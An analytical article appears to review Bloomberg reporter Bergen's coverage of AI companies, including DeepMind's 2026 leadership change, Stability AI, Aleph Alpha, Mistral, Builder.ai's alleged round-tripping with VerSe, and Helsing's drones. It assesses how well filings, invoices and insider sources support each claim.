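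On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over its daily operations and now reports directly to Pichai. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left the same day to start a company. Nolan (2026) noted in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Google had already lost Noam Shazeer, one of Gemini's leaders, to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Nine months earlier, Bergen and Purnell had credited Hassabis with helping keep important engineers at the company.

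The change also moved control of Google's AI work from London, where Hassabis is based, to California. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* that Kavukcuoglu had moved to Google's headquarters in Mountain View within the past year, and that oversight of Gemini went with him. Google and Hassabis said that he had chosen to step back to concentrate on science and long-term strategy. Reuters' sources tied the reorganisation to Google's effort to catch up, and two of them said that some teams were moving from DeepMind into Google itself. Hassabis may well have wanted a different job, but that wouldn't explain why the teams moved. Google has since released Gemini 4, which is among the strongest models available to the public.

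Bergen does not appear to have published an article about DeepMind in 2026. The latest story Fortune lists by him, from December 2025, is about OpenAI's profit margins on sales to businesses.

Bergen gives no opinion of his own on AI safety, risk or regulation in his articles on the air gap, Suleyman's leave and Google's recovery. The objections to military AI came from Google's employees, and a reporter assigned to Google would have covered their revolt whether or not he agreed with them. His hopes for regulation, mentioned earlier, were about YouTube, not AI.

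## Investigations of European AI companies from documents and insiders

The AI startups that Bergen covered from London were harder to examine than Google. As a public company, Alphabet publishes results every quarter, but a private company can usually keep its revenue and investment terms confidential. Bergen and his colleagues therefore relied on insiders and internal documents. In Britain they could also use the public company register, where even private companies must file accounts and name whoever controls them.

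### Stability AI

Stability AI is the London company behind Stable Diffusion, software that makes images from written descriptions. Investors valued it at about $1 billion in 2022. In March 2023, *Stability AI looks to raise funds at $4B valuation* (Roof, Bergen and Miller, 2023) reported that the company was seeking more money at about four times that valuation. The article's anonymous sources warned that Stability might not go ahead and that the valuation could change. Stability didn't comment, and the larger round never happened. The article could still be right about what Stability wanted, but no investor had agreed to the $4 billion valuation.

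Bergen and Metz (2023) reported in *Fresh off an Intel investment, Stability AI looks for buyers* that by November the company was looking for a buyer. Their sources said that Coatue Management, which had led the 2022 investment, had written to Stability's managers in October to demand that the chief executive, Emad Mostaque, step down. Coatue blamed him for the loss of senior managers and for the company's weak finances. Two people put Stability's spending at about $8 million a month, far more than it was earning.

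A spokesperson replied that Mostaque's leadership was "instrumental" to Stability's success and that, although several parties had shown interest, "we are not trying to sell the company". But one source said Stability had approached Cohere, a Canadian AI company, which declined to talk. Two sources said it had also approached Jasper, which makes marketing software.

The claim about money had better support, some of it from Mostaque. He had written on X that revenue was $1.2 million in August and on course for $3 million in November, which is less than half of $8 million. Figures in Endole's *Stability Ai Ltd*, a page compiled from the UK register, imply that the company had about £3.3 million in the bank and about £56 million in liabilities at the end of 2023. These figures also fit the sources' description, though the accounts may leave out some subsidiaries.

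Mostaque resigned in March 2024. In *Stability AI’s Emad Mostaque is out following an investor mutiny*, Metz and Bergen (2024) connected his exit to quarrels with investors and a series of staff departures. Mostaque himself said he was leaving to work on the concentration of power in AI. When Bloomberg texted him for comment, he joked that he had "returned to being a secret agent", a job several people said he had claimed to have once held. According to VentureBeat, he also said that his shares gave him a majority of the board vote. If so, the investors could press him to leave but probably couldn't vote him out.

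He kept those shares for another seven months. On 29 October 2024 Bloomberg (2024) reported from UK filings that Mostaque, who had owned at least 75 per cent of the company, had given up his controlling stake. Neither he nor Stability immediately replied. The register entry lists Stability AI, Inc as the new controller from 28 October. This is very good evidence that Mostaque no longer controlled the British company directly. But the entry gives no reason or price, and it doesn't identify the owners of Stability AI, Inc, so he may have kept a stake there.

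Stability is still in business. In its latest accounts, filed in December 2025, it reported turnover of £43.9 million for 2024, though its liabilities exceeded its assets by £41.7 million.

### Aleph Alpha

In November 2023, the German startup Aleph Alpha announced that it had raised more than $500 million. Germany's economy minister, Robert Habeck, stood beside its chief executive, Jonas Andrulis, at the announcement, and the company became the country's main hope for a large language model to rival American ones. Ten months later, Bergen (2024) reported in *This German startup is Europe’s best hope for developing AI advancement* that the company had stopped trying to build one.

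Aleph Alpha had already said a week earlier that it would concentrate on PhariaAI, software that helps companies and governments use AI models, including those of its rivals. It would still develop its own models, but it no longer aimed to outperform OpenAI or Meta. "Just having an European LLM is not sufficient as a business model," Andrulis told Bergen. He blamed the cost of computing and the dominance of a few rich companies.

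Bergen's reporting suggested that Aleph Alpha had problems of its own. Most of the $500 million was not investment in the usual sense. A foundation set up by the retail billionaire Dieter Schwarz provided €300 million as a ten-year research grant, and only €110 million bought shares. The rest came from revenue guarantees by the investors. The company confirmed this structure only long after the announcement.

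According to documents viewed by Bloomberg, Aleph Alpha forecast €5.9 million in sales for 2023 but took in just under €1 million, and it told investors to expect €20 million in 2024 and €70 million in 2025. Two people familiar with the finances said that by September 2024 the company had about €20 million in annual recurring revenue, an estimate of a year's income from continuing contracts. If the guarantees counted as sales, some of that revenue may have come from the company's own backers.

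Andrulis would say only that the company was on track to beat its 2024 targets, and a spokesperson promised a "solid double-digit million figure". People familiar with the matter said investors had considered replacing Andrulis as chief executive, but the board's chair, Andre Retterath, said directors had not. Both accounts could be true, since investors can discuss a replacement without raising it with the board.

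Insiders also described slow decisions and a reluctance to sell outside Germany, where Andrulis said the company did 90 to 95 per cent of its business. These explanations are less certain than the missed forecast, because insiders can easily disagree about why a company is struggling. Fortune (2026) reported that Aleph Alpha struck a deal in April 2026 with Cohere, which had reportedly turned Stability away.

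### Mistral

Aleph Alpha's retreat left the Paris startup Mistral as the main European developer of large language models. On 27 January 2025, Benoit Berthelot and Bergen profiled Jean-Charles Samuelian-Werve, one of Mistral's most influential backers. *Mistral’s secret powerbroker keeps Europe’s AI hopes alive* (2025), Fortune's syndicated copy of the profile, describes him as the company's "de facto chief strategist, broker and consigliere", although his formal position was board member and co-founding adviser.

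Samuelian-Werve runs Alan, a French health insurer. In 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, he pitched the telecoms billionaire Xavier Niel a two-page plan for a French state-backed AI non-profit. The plan became Mistral when he teamed up with its three founding engineers. He said he had brought in a "large majority" of the investors who valued the company at €5.8 billion in 2024. He met its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, every week and sometimes joined sales meetings.

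Most of the evidence came from named sources. Paul Murphy of Lightspeed Venture Partners, which led Mistral's first financing, confirmed that investors had heard about the company through Samuelian-Werve. But nearly everyone who praised him had invested in Mistral, Alan or both, so they had a financial interest in his reputation. Alan was also a Mistral shareholder and rented it office space. Berthelot and Bergen reported that Mistral's investors did not mind his two roles.

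The article relied on anonymous sources for its most sensitive claim, that Mistral had discussed partnerships with Meta and Apple. Mistral and Meta declined to comment, and Apple didn't respond. Venture capitalists took the talks as a sign that someone might buy the startup. Samuelian-Werve and Mensch denied that it was for sale, and Mensch said the company was working towards a stock market listing. Mistral had never published its revenue, so readers couldn't tell whether it could afford to stay independent.

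The company has grown since. In *Mistral*, Ostrovsky (2026) put its value at nearly $14 billion in April 2026. Mistral released a new model, Large 4, in October.

### Builder.ai and round-tripping

Builder.ai, another London startup, sold a way to make apps with little or no coding. It raised more than $450 million from investors including Microsoft and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, and was at one point valued at about $1.5 billion. It collapsed in the spring of 2025. Bloomberg reported first on a modest correction to its accounts and later on an allegation of fraud.

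Bloomberg's *Microsoft-Backed AI Firm Hires Auditors After Overstating Sales* (2025) reported on 31 March that Builder.ai had cut its sales estimates for the second half of 2024 by about 25 per cent, which the company confirmed. On 22 May, Bloomberg's *Startup Builder.ai Overestimated Sales by 300% to Creditors* (2025) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the company had forecast 2024 sales of $220 million when it asked for an emergency loan and later disclosed that the real figure was about $50 million. The lenders seized most of its cash, partly because of the discrepancy, and Builder.ai said it would file for bankruptcy.

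On 31 May, Yazhou Sun, Bergen and Newley Purnell published *Builder.ai faked business with Indian firm VerSe to inflate sales, sources say*, about sales the startup had already recorded rather than forecasts. They alleged that from 2021 to 2024 Builder.ai had billed VerSe Innovation, an Indian social media and news company, for about as much as VerSe billed it. This is called round-tripping when the purpose is to make money that goes out and comes back look like real sales.

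Suppose, for example, that an app maker has $10 million in real sales and $12 million in costs. It bills a friendly company $5 million for an app it never builds, the friendly company bills it $5 million for advertising that never runs, and both pay.

| | Real business | With the false bills |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | $10 million | $15 million |
| Costs | $12 million | $17 million |
| Loss | $2 million | $2 million |

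The app maker has no more money than before, but its sales appear to be 50 per cent higher. Investors often value a young, unprofitable company at a multiple of its sales. At ten times sales, the false bills would raise its value from $100 million to $150 million. The other company's reported sales also rise by $5 million. If each company sends several bills of different sizes in different months, the matching totals are harder to notice.

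The allegation against Builder.ai depends on whether anyone did the work, because the same bills would be legitimate if one company had built the app and the other had run the advertising at a fair price.

Sun and colleagues had documents showing that the two companies invoiced each other for similar amounts, with Builder.ai paying VerSe and a subsidiary, Quark Media Tech, for services such as marketing. People familiar with the situation said Builder.ai had collected close to $60 million from VerSe over the four years for services such as app development. Citing both these people and the documents, the reporters wrote that the companies appeared to have varied the timing and size of the invoices to avoid suspicion. Only the people, not the documents, supported the claim that in many cases neither side provided anything.

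VerSe denied all the allegations, and its co-founder Umang Bedi called the accusation that it had recorded services it didn't receive or provide "absolutely baseless and false". VerSe said that outside organisations had verified the services, and it disputed that the two companies routinely billed each other for similar sums. In a statement quoted by eWeek, it also denied that anyone had spaced out the invoices to hide an arrangement. Builder.ai declined to comment, but it had already acknowledged discrepancies in its past sales, without saying how large they were.

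Deloitte signed off VerSe's accounts for the year to March 2024 as "true and fair", but found that the company lacked "appropriate internal controls" in several areas, including advertising revenue and dealings with suppliers. It warned that this could lead to material errors in the accounts. Bedi called these common process problems and said that Deloitte had found no material misstatement. Weak controls over suppliers would make it easier to pay for work that nobody did, but they don't show that this happened.

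The reporters also described public signs of friendship between Bedi and Builder.ai's founder, Sachin Dev Duggal. In 2023 Duggal posted a photo of them outside 10 Downing Street and called Bedi "my main man". Bedi said they had met only two or three times, though he had invested about $10,000 in Duggal's company around 2017. This is weak evidence of collusion, since founders often flatter their business partners online.

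US prosecutors had demanded Builder.ai's financial statements, accounting policies and customer list. These records could help answer the question the invoices left open. The company was in insolvency proceedings by June 2025, according to DealStreetAsia's *Builder.ai faked revenue with India's VerSe Innovation through round-tripping*.

### What filings, invoices and insiders can prove

A public filing is the easiest of these sources to check because anyone can look up Stability's entry on the UK register. The company is also legally required to make it accurate. But a filing contains only what the form requires, and it can arrive late. Stability submitted its 2023 accounts in December 2024, more than a year after insiders had told Bergen and Metz about its finances.

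An invoice is even narrower evidence, because it records one company's claim that another owes it money. A payment record can confirm that the money moved. Two sets of matching invoices are suspicious, but other records, such as the missing app's code or the advertising campaign's results, would be needed to prove that the work was fictitious. Readers also couldn't inspect the Builder.ai documents, so they had to trust Bloomberg's description of them.

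Insiders can explain what a document leaves out, such as why someone sent an invoice and whether any work followed. They may also be mistaken, have a grudge or want to shift blame. The case against Builder.ai is strongest on the similar bills, which appear in both the insiders' accounts and the documents. It is weaker on the claim that no services were provided, which VerSe disputes and the invoices couldn't prove or disprove.

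### Helsing

Bergen's other large investigation of 2025 was about weapons, a field where secrecy makes documents even harder to get. Helsing, a Munich defence company, began in 2021 by making AI software for military equipment. By December 2024, investors had valued it at €5 billion. That month, Bloomberg's *AI Startup Helsing Is Now Making Attack Drones For Europe* (2024) reported that it had developed its own strike drone, the HX-2. Helsing had no contracts for the HX-2 then and declined to demonstrate its drones. It was already supplying software for 4,000 simpler plywood drones, the HF-1, which Germany was paying to send to Ukraine.

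Both drones were supposed to overcome Russian jamming, which blocks GPS and cuts the link between a drone and its pilot. Helsing's software, Altra, uses a camera and AI to work out the drone's position from images of the ground below. Helsing said humans would keep full control.

In April 2025 Bergen drew on about 40 sources to question whether Helsing's products justified its valuation. The critics included former employees, investors and military experts, according to the encyclopedia article *Helsing (company)*. The Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi summarised their complaints in *Bloomberg summarizes the criticism of Helsing drones*. Oleksandr Karpiuk, a Ukrainian officer, said an HF-1 cost €16,700 and a similar drone no more than €2,200. Other Ukrainian soldiers said Helsing's software worked less well than the software on much cheaper drones.

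The website of Terminal Autonomy, Helsing's manufacturing partner, supported part of the complaint. It advertised the HF-1 for up to €1,800 without Helsing's software. If Karpiuk's figure was right, the software and Helsing's margin made up almost nine-tenths of the price. A Helsing representative said the drone cost less than Karpiuk's figure but wouldn't give the real price, so the size of the mark-up remained unproven.

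Helsing replied that its pricing met the standards of the German and Ukrainian defence ministries. It also said that drones with its software had destroyed equipment worth up to 20 times their own cost, but that is the best result and little guide to how an average drone performed. Maksym Sheremet, the founder of a Kyiv drone laboratory, offered a more useful defence, saying that Altra had had problems but now worked very well and could hit targets 75 kilometres away. Helsing updated the software every week, so critics and admirers may have used different versions.

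The article also examined Helsing's announcement that it would supply Ukraine with 6,000 HX-2 drones. Germany's defence ministry had not yet committed to paying for them and would do so only once Helsing met certain conditions. Helsing said several European countries were testing the drone.

Bloomberg obtained a stronger document the following winter, shortly before Bergen formally added defence to his beat. Kyiv Post reported that Bloomberg's article of 19 January 2026 relied on a German defence ministry presentation from November 2025 and on five people in Germany and Ukraine. Helsing had delivered about half of the 4,000 HF-1s, and some 40 per cent of those were still in storage. In frontline tests by Ukraine's 14th Regiment, only a quarter of the HX-2s took off. According to the presentation, both models also lacked the AI components they needed to recognise targets and guide themselves.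 This finding was particularly serious because the AI was what Helsing offered over cheaper drones.

A spokeswoman for the ministry said its management had not reviewed or approved the presentation, which limits the presentation's authority but doesn't make the test results wrong. Helsing (2026) replied the same day that the HX-2 had passed its frontline tests and had approval for combat use. The company said more than six Ukrainian units wanted to order it, and the unit that tested it had asked for over 1,000 more. These requests are a good sign, but they aren't funded orders, and Bloomberg had reported that Germany planned no follow-up order until Ukraine expressed interest.

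Later evidence on accuracy is thin. Militarnyi's *WELT* reported that the German newspaper Welt had obtained a Ukrainian document according to which the HX-2 hit its target in 5 of 14 cases. The causes of the misses included unstable video and difficulty locking on to targets. Fourteen cases are too few for a reliable hit rate, but the faults were mostly technical and had little to do with Russian air defences.

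Torsten Reil, Helsing's co-chief executive, told a Bloomberg conference in October 2025 that defence startups were in a bubble and that 80 per cent of those in Europe "probably won't make it", according to Bloomberg's *Helsing Co-CEO Reil Warns of Defense Tech Bubble in Europe* (2025). Helsing itself raised $1.8 billion in July 2026 at a valuation of $18 billion, both German records, according to GTAI's *German Defense Start-Up Sets New VC Record* (2026). That month, DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) reported that the German army would soon receive Helsing's combat drones too.
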